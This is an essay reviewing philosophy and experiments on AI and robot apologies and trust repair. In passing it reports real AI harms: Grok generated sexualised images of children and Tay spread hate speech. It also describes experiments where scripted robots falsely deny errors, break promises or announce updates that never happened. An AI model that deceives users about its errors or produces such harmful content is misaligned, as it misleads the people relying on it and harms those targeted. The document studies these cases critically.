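The differences in apology rates come from games in which the models also knew what had happened one round earlier. Without that history, Claude's difference was larger, at 37 points, and Mistral's was zero because it apologised every time. Knowing about the earlier round therefore did not make either model's apologies follow fault more closely. Offering compensation was not enough to make an apology reliable either. When Ufeoshi and colleagues let the models take on part of the other player's penalty, apologies with compensation after a betrayal led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini but not for Claude and Mistral.

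The models chose when to apologise, so these results don't show that apologising changed what they did next. The game is also an easy test of follow-through, because a model can cooperate just by choosing to, whereas an assistant that intends to read the right timetable, in whatever sense it can intend anything, may still read the wrong one.

### Remorse, or a record and a commitment

Among people, remorse is hard to leave out of an apology for a serious wrong. But Bennett (2022), in *What Goes On When We Apologize?*, argues that people also believe an apology changes what they owe each other. On his account, they believe it lifts an obligation on others to keep their distance from the wrongdoer and makes the wrongdoer personally accountable to the recipient for behaving properly in future. Bennett also treats an apology as an expression of remorse, so his account doesn't support leaving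 remorse out. Accountability is a separate difficulty for a chatbot, since the assistant loses nothing if the traveller complains to it about the bus, and adding feelings would not change that.

Her complaint is that the assistant misinformed her. In *Epistemic apologies*, Magnell and Dahl (2026) argue that people already apologise for epistemic failures, or failures to meet the standards that govern knowledge and belief. They suggest that such an apology serves as a basis for repairing the epistemic relationship between the person who broke the standard and the person who suffered from it. This seems more attainable for a chatbot, since an explanation such as "I read the summer timetable" requires no guilt.

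Even so, Magnell and Dahl hold that people take responsibility for epistemic and moral failures through conversations with the same structure and the same kinds of moves, so they are not proposing a lighter apology with the responsibility removed. If a chatbot cannot take responsibility for a harm, it probably can't take responsibility for a false answer either. It can still give the traveller some of what she needs for the repair.

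A supposed paradox that Magnell sets out to dissolve in *What's the Point of Apologising?* helps show what else the traveller needs. Someone who apologises properly accepts that the victim is right to feel as she does, yet asks her to stop feeling that way. Magnell blames the paradox on the assumption that what people owe each other doesn't change. A similar puzzle arises about trust in a chatbot, but there the assumption that nothing has changed may be correct. If the assistant is the same as before and apologises to everyone who complains, the traveller was right to lower her trust and has no reason to raise it again.

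An accurate record of the error and a credible commitment would be enough for calibrated trust, even without remorse. A chatbot can often supply the record, but the commitment usually has to come from whoever can change the system.

### Whether people may make a machine apologise

Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, assumes that present robots cannot be responsible for anything, and asks whether people may build them to apologise anyway. The initial objection is that a robot that apologises encourages people to hold it responsible, because to apologise is to admit that one did the act, that it was wrong and that one is responsible. This draws attention away from the robot's developers and operators, who may then never fix the fault. Kureha repeats an example from earlier writers in which a robot accidentally injures a child, apologises and promises to improve.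 The child may trust it again even though nothing about it has improved.

A reviewer suggested that the robot could send its developers an error report every time it apologised. Kureha replies that the listener still could not tell whether anyone had acted on the report. People who apologise usually at least commit themselves to putting things right, and the robot's apology lacks that commitment.

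Another defence is that people suspend their disbelief about robots, as they do with characters in a film. Kureha doubts that this extends to responsibility. Psychologists have found that people resist the idea that robots have experiences but not the idea that they have agency, which includes self-control and moral understanding. A user could therefore be sure that an assistant feels nothing and still blame it for a missed bus.

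Kureha does not rule out apologies by robots, however. Erica, an android from Hiroshi Ishiguro's laboratory, apologises when it fails to make out what someone said, and the only harm is that the person has to repeat a sentence. Human apologies can also misplace responsibility, and some businesses supply agents to apologise for what their clients did. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, did much more serious harm when it spread hate speech at the urging of a malicious user. Kureha thinks Microsoft was right to make the apology itself, because an apology from Tay could have obscured the company's negligence.

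Kureha concludes that people must judge each case by how badly the humans behind the machine behaved, how much users believe the machine is to blame, and how the apology affects what users do. A wrong ferry time is closer to Erica's lapse than to Tay's, but the apology for it led someone to stop checking. The effect on behaviour may therefore matter most when judging an AI adviser's apology. Kureha ends by imagining a robot that chooses never to apologise, to question the human habit of apologising for trifles. Whether assistants should apologise at all depends partly on what we think of that habit.

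### Empty, deceptive or evasive

Critics of machine apologies often combine three charges. One is that the apology is empty, which is the main charge in Magnus and colleagues' paper. They call chatbot apologies "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made with indifference to the truth, but they admit that the technical sense does not quite fit, since an apology is neither true nor false. They suggest that a bullshit apology is one made without regard for the moral record, meaning what happened and who wronged whom. The charge weakens as a system's apologies match its errors more closely. An empty apology may also be harmless. For example, callers who hear a bank's recorded apology for a long wait know that it is a recording and which bank is keeping them waiting.

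Whether an apology deceives depends on what people come to believe because of it. Kureha is not convinced that giving a false impression is always wrong, and thinks it goes too far to say that people are obliged to see the world accurately. For trust, a false belief about the machine's feelings is less dangerous than a false belief about its next answer. The ferry assistant's promise would have misled the traveller just as badly without the words "very sorry". Authenticity is a separate question, and it arises even when a person is the one apologising. In *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, Battisti (2025) accepts that writing an apology to a partner with a chatbot's help may do the relationship some good, but argues that it cannot fully meet the standard of authenticity that applies between partners.

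The last charge, that the apology hides who is responsible, could hold even if a machine felt real remorse. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated a sexualised image of two young girls. According to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), Grok then wrote a statement of deep regret because a user asked for one, while xAI had been silent for days. The statement gave the date, described the offence, mentioned the law and added that xAI was reviewing the matter, so it met the part of Smith's list about the record fairly well. 512 Pixels' *Grok Gleefully Makes Heinous Content* reproduces a defiant refusal to apologise that Grok also wrote on request.

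Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) criticises Reuters, CNBC and other outlets for headlines claiming that Grok had apologised and was fixing its safeguards. Readers could easily have assumed that someone had accepted responsibility. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM* (2026) reports that when X, the social network where Grok operates, responded officially, it did not apologise and blamed the users who had written the prompts. Microsoft, by contrast, admitted that it had not adequately tested its chatbot Tay against abuse, so the public knew who was at fault and what needed fixing.

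## Experiments with robots that fail once and robots that keep failing

Robots that try to repair trust after a mistake end up only slightly more trusted than robots that make no attempt. *Repairing Trust in Robots?*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, found this by comparing each repair with a no-repair condition across 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

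Esterwood and Robert (2022) had reviewed the same field three years earlier and were more hopeful, describing apologies, denials, explanations and promises as each generally effective. Both conclusions could be right, because with thousands of participants a difference can be reliable and still too small to matter to any one user. A small average can also hide larger effects in opposite directions. In some of the experiments below, a repair helped considerably, and in one, robots that apologised did worse than robots that stayed silent.

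### One broken promise

The accountant experiments suggested that people should apologise for failures of competence and deny failures of integrity. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) tested whether the same holds for a robot in the room. In the study, 82 people played a tablet game against a small humanoid called Echo. Over ten one-minute rounds, both players shot at asteroids for points. Occasionally one of them received a power-up, which they could use either to blast every asteroid on the screen or to freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Echo promised before round 3 not to freeze the player, then did so during that round.

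Depending on the version, Echo then either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, which made the failure one of competence, or celebrated, which made it one of integrity. After the round, it either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied having pressed the button. In round 4, the players got a power-up of their own and could take revenge.

| Echo's reaction during round 3 | Echo's statement after the round | Players who froze Echo in round 4 |
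|---|---|---|
| Blames a wrong button | Apology | 14% |
| Blames a wrong button | Denial | 29% |
| Celebrates | Apology | 30% |
| Celebrates | Denial | 60% |

Blasting asteroids earned players about 90 points on average and freezing Echo only about 58, so the 60% in the last row were mostly giving up points to punish it. That percentage was twice the one in the row above, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It should have been lower if denial were the better response to an integrity failure.

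The trust ratings players gave after the game fit the human pattern better. On a seven-point scale, Echo scored 3.54 when it apologised for pressing the wrong button and 2.73 when it denied pressing it. After the integrity failure, the denial scored higher than the apology, but not significantly. Sebo and colleagues suggest that freezing Echo was an immediate, visceral response, while people had time to reflect when they answered the questionnaire.

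Players also rated how strongly they agreed that Echo had lied to them. The average was 6.50 out of 7 among those who heard it celebrate and then apologise, and 5.05 among those who heard it celebrate and then deny everything, even though the apology was true and the denial was a second lie. The wording may explain this, because in the apology Echo admitted that it had made a promise and broken it. Sebo and colleagues do not recommend that designers exploit this result. A false denial can mislead people about what a robot can do, and it can backfire if they discover it, as the accountant's did.

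Echo never stayed silent, so the experiment shows that apologising was better than denying, at least after the competence failure. It does not show that apologising was better than saying nothing. Freezing Echo also measures retaliation more than reliance. Most players said that strategy had influenced their choices, and someone who did not freeze Echo may simply have wanted the points. The difference between the competence and integrity versions had disappeared by the players' second power-up, in round 6.

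Twenty players felt that they had promised not to freeze Echo in return, and 90% of them never froze it, even though Echo had broken its own promise, compared with 52% of the other players. The twenty also trusted Echo more at the end, possibly because they were trusting people to begin with.

### A refusal, a reason and the right moment

A single rating after a repair can miss effects that take time to appear. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 38 people to rate their trust in a robot throughout a firefighting game. Each player searched a burning building alongside the robot, and some fires needed both of them. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when the player called. It told half the players only "I'm busy" and told the others that it had to help someone evacuate first. In both versions it was helping someone, and it came back 30 seconds later. The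 trust ratings, out of ten, were as follows.

| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Busy, with the reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation made little difference at first but a large difference by the end. An experimenter who stopped after the refusal would have concluded that explaining doesn't work. The curt robot also regained about half of the trust it had lost just by returning and doing its job.

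In this case the restored trust was probably deserved. The reason was true and the robot was as useful as before, so players who never heard the reason were left trusting it too little. But the evidence that explaining helped is weaker than it looks. Scores on a longer trust questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, fell by 6.35 points for the curt robot and by 5.79 points for the one that explained itself. These drops are nearly the same size, but Webb and colleagues count them in favour of explaining because only the curt robot's drop was statistically significant.

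The firefighting robot had made a choice, and choices may be harder to explain away than errors. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), explaining an error repaired every aspect of the partner's perceived trustworthiness, while explaining a deliberate choice repaired only perceived ability, not benevolence or integrity. Webb's players, however, rated the robot's integrity higher after it explained its choice, perhaps because they considered rescuing someone a very good reason.

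The 2025 experiment also found no difference between human and robot partners, which supports the view that people apply social rules to machines. Other results fit the rival view, that people regard a machine's own faults as permanent. Webb and colleagues describe a navigation task by Bai and Chen in which a robot regained the most trust by blaming outside causes for its failure. However, *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews studies which found that apologies accepting blame can work better than denials, and that a denial can be worse than no attempt at repair. The two sets of results may be compatible, because an excuse differs from a denial in that a robot that blames a faulty map still admits it went the wrong way.

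Robinette and colleagues studied the timing of trust repair in simulated emergencies, where people had to decide whether to follow a robot out of a building after it had already failed them. Trying to repair trust worked better when the robot next asked people to trust it than straight after the mistake. Webb and colleagues summarise the result differently, saying that fewer people followed the robot if it tried to repair trust after the violation than if it did so "during". They take this as support for explaining a failure while it is happening, but both repairs in Robinette's comparison came after the mistake.

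If so, a repair changes behaviour most when it comes just before a decision. That would be useful if the robot had since learned the way out. If it hasn't, a person who follows it because it apologised may be worse off than one who looks for an exit sign.

### A teammate that stops contributing

*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compared five responses to a robot's mistake: silence, an apology, a denial, an explanation and an offer of compensation. Compensation did best, increasing people's trust and their willingness to work with the robot again, and reducing their discomfort.

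A master's thesis, *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023), gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Nagy analysed data from 217 people who searched an online maze for coins with a robot teammate called Pepper. After each of seven 30-second rounds, the player and Pepper each chose whether to pool their coins or keep them, without knowing the other's choice. Pooling earned the team a good return if both contributed coins, but the team earned nothing if either contributed none. Pepper contributed coins in the first three rounds. From round 4 onwards, it either found no coins (the competence failure) or found some and kept them (the integrity failure). After each failure, it either sent a message or stayed silent.

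At the end, players rated how far they trusted Pepper's performance, on a seven-point scale.

| Pepper's response | Found no coins | Kept its coins |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 4.04 | 4.27 |
| Silence | 3.75 | 4.16 |
| Denial | 3.65 | 3.89 |
| Apology | 3.29 | 3.39 |
| Explanation | 3.05 | 3.47 |

Apologies and explanations, the best repairs in the meta-analysis, scored lower than silence in both columns. Each group had only 14 to 28 people and their scores varied widely, so chance could explain many of these gaps, including the one between apology and silence when Pepper found no coins.

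The gap was wider for moral trust, which covers honesty and good will. A Pepper robot that kept its coins and apologised scored 1.90, while one that kept them and said nothing scored about 3 on each of the three parts of the scale. The first robot apologised after every round and then kept its coins again, which players may well have come to see as hypocrisy. The robot that gave explanations also scored higher, at 2.80, even though one of its explanations was that it had found a lot of coins and wanted them for itself.

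The success of compensation is harder to interpret because Pepper never delivered what it offered. After a competence failure, it offered to find extra coins in the next round or to add some of its points to the team score, but Nagy had fixed its score at zero for the rest of the game. The robot that earned the most trust after failing to find coins was therefore one that kept offering coins it would not deliver. If the published experiment used the same script, its title recommends compensation based only on offers.

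### Three errors in a warehouse

Once Nagy's robot began to fail, it failed in every round. Robots more often fail from time to time, and much of the research on that pattern comes from the Michigan group. Esterwood's *Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* lists among the group's work a simulated warehouse that other researchers can use for free. In the simulation, a robot picks boxes to load onto a truck, and a human checker compares each box's serial number with the one on a monitor, then approves or rejects the box. Checkers gain a point for each correct decision and lose one for each mistake.

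In one version, 400 people recruited online each checked ten boxes. In four groups, the robot picked the wrong box at boxes 3, 6 and 9. After each error it apologised, promised to do better, denied the error or said nothing, depending on the group. In a fifth group it made no errors. Participants rated their trust in the robot before and after boxes 3, 6 and 9.

*Three Strikes and You Are Out*, which Esterwood and Robert published in 2023, followed the same pattern of three errors with a repair after each. Its 240 participants heard apologies, denials, explanations or promises. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), none of the four could fully restore the robot's trustworthiness by the third error. Esterwood advises there that a robot should master a new task before it tries to repair trust, because otherwise it may lose that trust for good. This would also help people calibrate their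 trust, because the repair would come from a robot that had improved.

Webb and colleagues point out that the robot may have failed again before trust could recover. This is plausible because in their firefighting game, the benefit of an explanation appeared only over the tasks that followed. If an explanation needs four successful tasks to take effect, it will seem not to work when the robot fails again after two.

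The 400-person experiment mainly tested whether trust repair works better on people who think the robot has a mind. Before the task, participants rated how far the robot could feel things such as fear or joy, and how far it could plan and control itself. Apologies and denials repaired trust more effectively among people who thought the robot could feel, and for them both kept working after repeated errors. Whether people thought the robot could plan made no detectable difference, which is surprising if an apology is supposed to work by signalling an intention to do better.

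When the robot falsely claimed to have picked the correct box, people who thought it had feelings were more receptive to the claim, even though the checkers could see the error on the monitor. This should worry designers. In every group that saw errors, the robot was right 70% of the time, whatever it said and whether or not people thought it had feelings. A company could therefore make its robot's apologies more effective by giving it a friendlier manner, without making the robot any more accurate.

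Disposition also affects how people respond to apologies. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation, and generally trusting people were more receptive to apologies. But in a laboratory study, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), optimistic participants accepted single errors as normal and were largely indifferent to apologies. Pessimistic participants cared most about seeing the robot correct itself. Apologies may do little for the people who most need persuading, which is one possible reason for the small average effect.

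### Promises the robot does not keep

Thomas's *Robots who goof* describes an earlier study by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot that promised to do better seemed more benevolent and honest than one that apologised or denied the error. But a robot that keeps failing will break its promise.

In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023) tested apologies online with a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its non-verbal signals. Participants received either a general apology or one with an added warning or promise. Trust fell significantly when the robot broke a promise, compared with when it gave only a general apology. Uber riders reacted similarly to a third apology with a coupon after a third late trip.

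The extra loss of trust may be appropriate if trust should match the robot's reliability. Someone who hears a promise and then sees another failure has learned that the robot still makes the error and that its statements about its own future performance are unreliable. Someone who heard only "sorry" has learned only that the robot still makes the error. The promise would be a problem for a user who trusted the robot more because of it and had not yet seen the robot fail again, like the traveller who didn't check the bus time.

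Pepper's unkept offers of coins are hard to fit into this account, since players could see in the next round that no coins had arrived. Players may have taken the offers as concern for the team, or they may have preferred any offer to make up the loss over another "sorry". The warehouse promise is ambiguous for a different reason, because the robot said it would get the right box next time and did so twice before picking the wrong one again. Experimenters who compare promises with apologies need to report how soon the promise failed and whether people noticed.

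### How fast trust ought to fall

The warehouse is simple enough that we can calculate what a careful checker should believe. Suppose she starts with no opinion about the robot. A standard rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to what she has seen, so after *c* correct boxes out of *n* she estimates the robot's accuracy as (*c* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Before box 3 she has seen two correct boxes out of two, so her estimate is 3/4, or 75%. After the error on box 3 she has seen two out of three, so her estimate falls to 3/5, or 60%.

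| Error | Estimate just before | Estimate just after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 3 | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Box 6 | 71% | 63% | 9 points |
| Box 9 | 70% | 64% | 6 points |

Each error should reduce the checker's trust less than the one before, because she has more experience to weigh it against. Her estimate is slightly higher after the third error than after the first, so "three strikes and you are out" would be a poor rule for judging a robot that makes errors at a steady rate. Trust repair should not aim for full restoration either. After all ten boxes her estimate is 67%, and a repair that returned it to the original 75% would leave her trusting a 70% robot slightly too much. Many people probably start with a higher opinion of machines than this checker does, and their trust should permanently fall by more.

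The estimate also falls faster after an error than it rises after a success. Webb and colleagues mention an experiment by Alhaji and colleagues that found this pattern when people worked with a physical robot. Their trust grew gradually and dropped more sharply with each mistake. This asymmetry is mathematically justified for a robot that usually works, though it can look unfair to the robot.

These results don't show whether the warehouse participants trusted the robot too much or too little after three errors, because they gave ratings rather than percentages. The coin game is a better test because Pepper's ability collapsed. Among players whose Pepper found no coins and stayed silent, the average rating of its performance was 5.45 out of 7 after the first empty round, then 4.91, 4.50 and, after the fourth, 3.91, which is still near the middle of the scale.

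Behaviour changed even less. By their last decision, in round 7, players had seen Pepper contribute nothing three times in a row, but 78% still pooled their coins with it. Players abandoned the Pepper that kept its coins sooner, and 61% had stopped pooling by round 7. Nagy found no significant difference between the two kinds of failure, but the test had little chance of detecting one because it compared percentages for whole rounds instead of individual players.

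These figures suggest that people were slow to stop relying on an incompetent robot even without a repair. If so, a successful repair would have prolonged that reliance. But the group had only 23 people, and the design gave them little reason to switch. A player needed more than 17 points of her own to earn the individual bonus of $0.40, and one who had pooled her coins all along could hardly collect that many in the last 30 seconds. Some who stuck with Pepper may have been hoping for the team bonus of $1.40, or decided that their choice no longer mattered.

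### Short games with little to lose

Low stakes are a general weakness of these experiments. The warehouse experiment paid a $5 bonus to the participants with the most points, but the correct serial number was always on the monitor, so participants never had to rely on the robot. If trust requires vulnerability, as it does in Lee and See's definition, their ratings are closer to assessments of the robot's performance than to measures of trust. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues observe in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that researchers often define trust in terms of vulnerability and then overlook vulnerability itself. The evacuation studies come closer to making participants vulnerable, although people in a simulated fire know that they are not in danger.

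The experiments are also short. Echo's game had ten one-minute rounds, the firefighting game lasted about 20 minutes, and the warehouse task took at most 25. Over several weeks, a worker would learn which boxes the robot tends to get wrong and might stop listening to its apologies. Harland and colleagues ask researchers to pay more attention to such long-term outcomes.

Many participants never met a robot, because the warehouse, coin-game and broken-promise studies all ran online. In the 400-person experiment, researchers excluded and replaced another 296 people who failed attention checks. The final sample was therefore unusually attentive, and someone who works beside a robot all day may pay less attention.

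In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, participants met a robot that responded to its error with facial and vocal expressions. They felt better about the interaction afterward, but the expressions only partly repaired their beliefs about the robot's reliability and capabilities. After as few as two errors, they became less willing to give it the task again. The paper recommends that a robot that keeps failing ask a person to confirm its work or hand the task to a safer fallback. When the robot supplies information, the paper suggests that it also show the evidence, such as a photograph of the workspace, and a confidence score. These measures could prevent bad outcomes without making anyone trust the robot more.

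Most of these experiments, however, count a repair as successful if it raises trust. By that standard, a repair would have worked if it raised trust in either the firefighting robot, which deserved to be trusted again, or the coinless Pepper, which did not. The meta-analysis has the same ambiguity, since a small average effect is disappointing if the robots have improved but reassuring if they haven't. To distinguish deserved from undeserved trust, an experimenter could have two robots make the same error and give the same apology, fix only one of them, and count how often people then accept each robot's right answers and catch its wrong ones.

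## Experiments with AI advisers: what people say and what they do

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, varied what an AI said after a failure while keeping its later performance the same. All 300 participants worked with an AI that performed well, then badly, then well again. Any difference in trust between groups at the end was therefore due to either the messages they had read or chance.

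### One AI and five responses

The AI named pictures, and participants said whether they thought each name was right. Half the participants saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were easy to check, such as triangles and horses. Others were nearly impossible to check, because Pareek and colleagues had invented the shapes (one was a "Scleratice") or picked animals that few people know, such as the markhor and the perentie. Participants judged the AI correctly on more than 99% of the familiar shapes and 90% of the familiar animals. On the unfamiliar pictures they were right about half the time, roughly what they would have scored by guessing. They received no feedback on their judgments.

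Many people who use chatbots are in a similar position. The traveller could check what a chatbot told her about her own town, but not what it told her about the island.

The AI was simulated, so Pareek and colleagues could script its errors. It was right 80% of the time in the first phase of ten pictures, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. After each phase, participants rated their trust in it on a 12-item scale from 1 to 7. Over the second phase, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 among people who saw shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 among those who saw animals.

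Just before the third phase, four out of five participants read a message from the AI. The rest, in the no-repair condition, got no message. In every message, the AI first acknowledged that the participant's trust had fallen. It then apologised, denied that it was at fault, promised to do better, or announced that its underlying model had been updated, and ended by hoping that the participant could trust it again. The table shows how far trust after the third phase differed from trust in the no-repair condition, calculated from the comparisons between groups that Pareek and colleagues report.

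| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update message raised trust by about 0.7 points, roughly as much as trust had fallen when the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20%. Average trust ended up higher than it had been before the drop. The AI was equally accurate in every group, and participants were randomly assigned to messages, so the AI's performance cannot explain the difference.

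The evidence for the apology is weaker. It came second in both tasks and did significantly better than the denial, but its small lead over silence could be due to chance. Each group had only 30 people per task, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Much of the recovery also happened without an apology, because the AI got better, so the claim that the apology "restored trust" is incomplete.

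Participants' comments suggest how they interpreted the messages. One person gave the AI a second chance because it seemed regretful and had become more reliable, while another dismissed the apology because an AI has no feelings. Some people found the denial deceptive because they had just watched the AI get familiar things wrong. One participant distrusted the AI more after reading the promise, having assumed that it was already doing its best. That comment fits the view that people expect machines to be unable to change themselves. Someone with that expectation would have little use for a promise but good reason to be interested in a new model.

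Pareek and colleagues suggest that the update message worked partly by attributing the errors to something outside the AI, either a faulty algorithm or faulty training data. It is odd to treat the algorithm as outside the AI, because the algorithm named the pictures. A simpler explanation, also from attribution theory, is that the message made it sound as though the cause was gone.

### How much trust the update deserved

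Suppose a careful participant could check every answer and used the warehouse checker's rule, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to those she had seen. Her estimates of the AI's accuracy would be as follows.

| Point in the experiment | Answers she counts | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After the first phase | 8 right out of 10 | 75% |
| After the second phase | 10 right out of 20 | 50% |
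| After the third phase, if she thinks the AI is the same | 18 right out of 30 | 59% |
| After the third phase, if she thinks the model is new | 8 right out of 10 | 75% |

A true announcement of an update gives a user a reason to discard the AI's old record. An apology doesn't, and a promise does only if the user has grounds for believing it. So the update group was right to trust the AI more than the silent group did. Discarding the old record gave the update group no reason to trust the AI more than at the start, although people might reasonably expect an updated model to be better than the original.

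In the third phase the AI was right 80% of the time, so the people who had read a denial or nothing probably trusted it too little. Greater reliance was warranted in every group, but this was because the researchers had decided in advance that the AI would improve. Nobody had updated a model. The announcement was a sentence followed by a six-second pause, and a company could display both without changing its AI.

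Because every message came just before a real improvement, the experiment cannot show how the messages affect trust when a system stays unreliable. If a message raised trust, it also brought trust closer to the system's actual reliability.

Participants' comments suggest that people whose AI remained unreliable would partly protect themselves. One participant forgave the AI after it apologised, then lost trust again when it misidentified a cow. But this protection depends on recognising the mistake, which is easy with a cow. A user reassured by an apology would probably not notice if the AI misidentified a less familiar animal, such as a markhor.

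Participants could judge the AI's answers on unfamiliar pictures by how it had just done on a familiar one. If it had named the previous familiar picture correctly, the odds that they would accept its next unfamiliar name were about 1.6 times as high as after an error. Someone who accepted half of the names after a visible error would therefore have accepted roughly 62% after a visible success. Pareek and colleagues consider this a sensible way to calibrate trust, and it is, provided the AI is about equally good at both kinds of picture. An AI trained mostly on photographs of common animals would be much better at identifying horses than markhors, and its success with horses would mislead people.

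The method did not produce good decisions here either. If the AI's errors were spread evenly over familiar and unfamiliar pictures, a participant would have been right 60% of the time by accepting every unfamiliar name, and 80% of the time by accepting them all in the good phases and rejecting them all in the bad one. Participants were actually right about 50% of the time, so although they visibly adjusted their trust, they did worse than if they had accepted every name.

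Pareek and colleagues compared the five responses only on the trust questionnaire, not on how often people accepted the AI's names. The people who read about the update said they trusted the AI more, but experiments that have measured both trust and behavior suggest that people who report more trust do not necessarily follow an AI's advice more often.

### One wrong answer in twenty

A single early mistake is closer to what people encounter with a good chatbot than a whole phase in which the AI is wrong 80% of the time. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. Each participant also received one form of help other than an apology: a confidence score, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback.

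Trust fell immediately after the error, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. The recovery was much the same for all three forms of repair, but the study had no condition without repair, so the three could have been equally useful or equally useless. With about 23 people for each form, only a large difference between them could have been detected.

The shape of the curve is less discouraging than it looks, because the careful checker's estimate also rises quickly after the error and then flattens. After *n* answers of which one was wrong, her rule gives an estimate of *n* / (*n* + 2), which is 60% just after the error on the third question, 75% after the sixth, 83% after the tenth and 91% after the last. Her estimate was 75% before the error, so three further correct answers bring it back to that level.

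The participants' trust in the model recovered more slowly. Their ratings of how reliable each answer was recovered much sooner, and some participants expressed lasting distrust even though the later answers were accurate. They probably ended up trusting the model too little on trivia, so a repair that sped up the recovery would have helped them. Some caution would still have been reasonable before asking the model about something else, such as bus times, because 19 correct trivia answers are weak evidence of its accuracy on other subjects.

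Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may permanently damage how well people calibrate their trust, but twenty questions in one sitting are too few to establish that. A person who used the model every day for a month would have far more successes to weigh against the one mistake, although the mistake might make some people stop using it before then.

### Why people desert an algorithm

People who see an algorithm make a mistake tend to lose trust in it faster than in a human adviser who makes the same mistake, and they may abandon it even when its advice is better than the human's. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In such cases, repairing trust so that people keep using the algorithm would improve their decisions. The term does not apply when the algorithm is the worse adviser, because abandoning it is then sensible.

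Researchers ran two studies to test whether apologies can counter algorithm aversion, described in *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI. Participants took advice from either an AI or a human expert. They saw some accurate estimates and then a large error, after which the adviser did nothing, only apologised, or apologised and named a cause. The tasks were estimating weights, which have a correct answer, and scoring attractiveness, which is subjective.

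The measure of reliance was the "weight of advice", which is the share of the distance between a person's own estimate and the adviser's that the person moves after hearing the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 70 kilograms, hears 90 from the AI and settles on 80 has moved halfway toward the advice, so their weight of advice is 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1.

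After an error and an apology, the weight of advice fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. In the example, a fall of 0.45 would mean the person who used to move from 70 to 80 now moved only to 71. Reliance on the AI fell further in the weight task than in the attractiveness task, perhaps because people expect a machine to be good at questions with a definite answer.

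People's stated confidence in the advice did not show the same pattern. It did not fall significantly more for the AI than for the human, or for weights than for attractiveness. In both studies, people who were more confident in the advice also used it more, but an experimenter who had asked only about confidence would have missed the algorithm aversion.

When the AI apologized without giving a cause, it restored neither confidence nor reliance. Giving a cause helped restore reliance in the weight task but not in the attractiveness task, and an external cause helped more than an internal one. The accountant who did not know the tax code, by contrast, regained more trust by blaming herself. This difference fits the view that people see a machine's own faults as permanent.

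Some repair was probably warranted in the weight task. The AI had been accurate until then, and an adviser with that record should not lose most of its influence over one error. But the wording of the two causes makes the result less reassuring. The internal explanation was that the AI did not yet support specific features in the image, and the external one was that the information fed into it had not included similar images.

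The internal and external versions give almost the same warning to someone deciding what to do about the next image. Both mean that the AI is likely to be wrong again on images like the one it failed on, and neither is a reason to doubt it on others. The internal version even suggests the limitation may be temporary. If people relied on the AI more after the external version, they were responding to where that version placed the blame, since it gave them no better information about which estimates to use.

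A more precise test would follow the apology with two sets of images, one similar to the image the AI got wrong and one not. If the apology repaired trust appropriately, reliance would stay low for the similar images and recover for the others. Average reliance across both sets could rise either because people had learned where the AI was weak or because they had forgotten that it was weak.

### When admitting the fault works better

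Liao (2026), in *AI: "It's My Fault" or "It's Not My Fault"?*, a master's thesis from Taiwan, found the opposite effect of blame on trust. In an online experiment, participants were part of a human-AI team that made a wrong decision, over which the AI had either a lot of power or a little. The AI then apologised, blaming either itself or an external cause. Participants trusted the AI more when it blamed itself.

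Neither apology restored trust to its level before the error. The apology did not significantly raise trust in the AI, but it did raise trust in the human teammates. Liao suggests that participants saw the humans as the final supervisors. After the AI apologised, people also assigned more responsibility to it and less to the humans. This is close to what Kureha feared, that a machine's apology would draw attention away from the people involved. If a human teammate should have caught the error, participants' trust in that person rose when it should have fallen.

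The two findings about blame may conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different outcomes. Liao reported how much people trusted the AI, whereas the clearest effect in the weight task was on how much of its advice they used. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that draws this distinction between bystanders, who evaluate advice without acting on it, and decision-makers, who have to choose whether to follow it. People rating an AI teammate on a questionnaire may reward it for accepting blame, but when they have to commit to an estimate, an admitted flaw in the adviser is a reason to doubt its advice.

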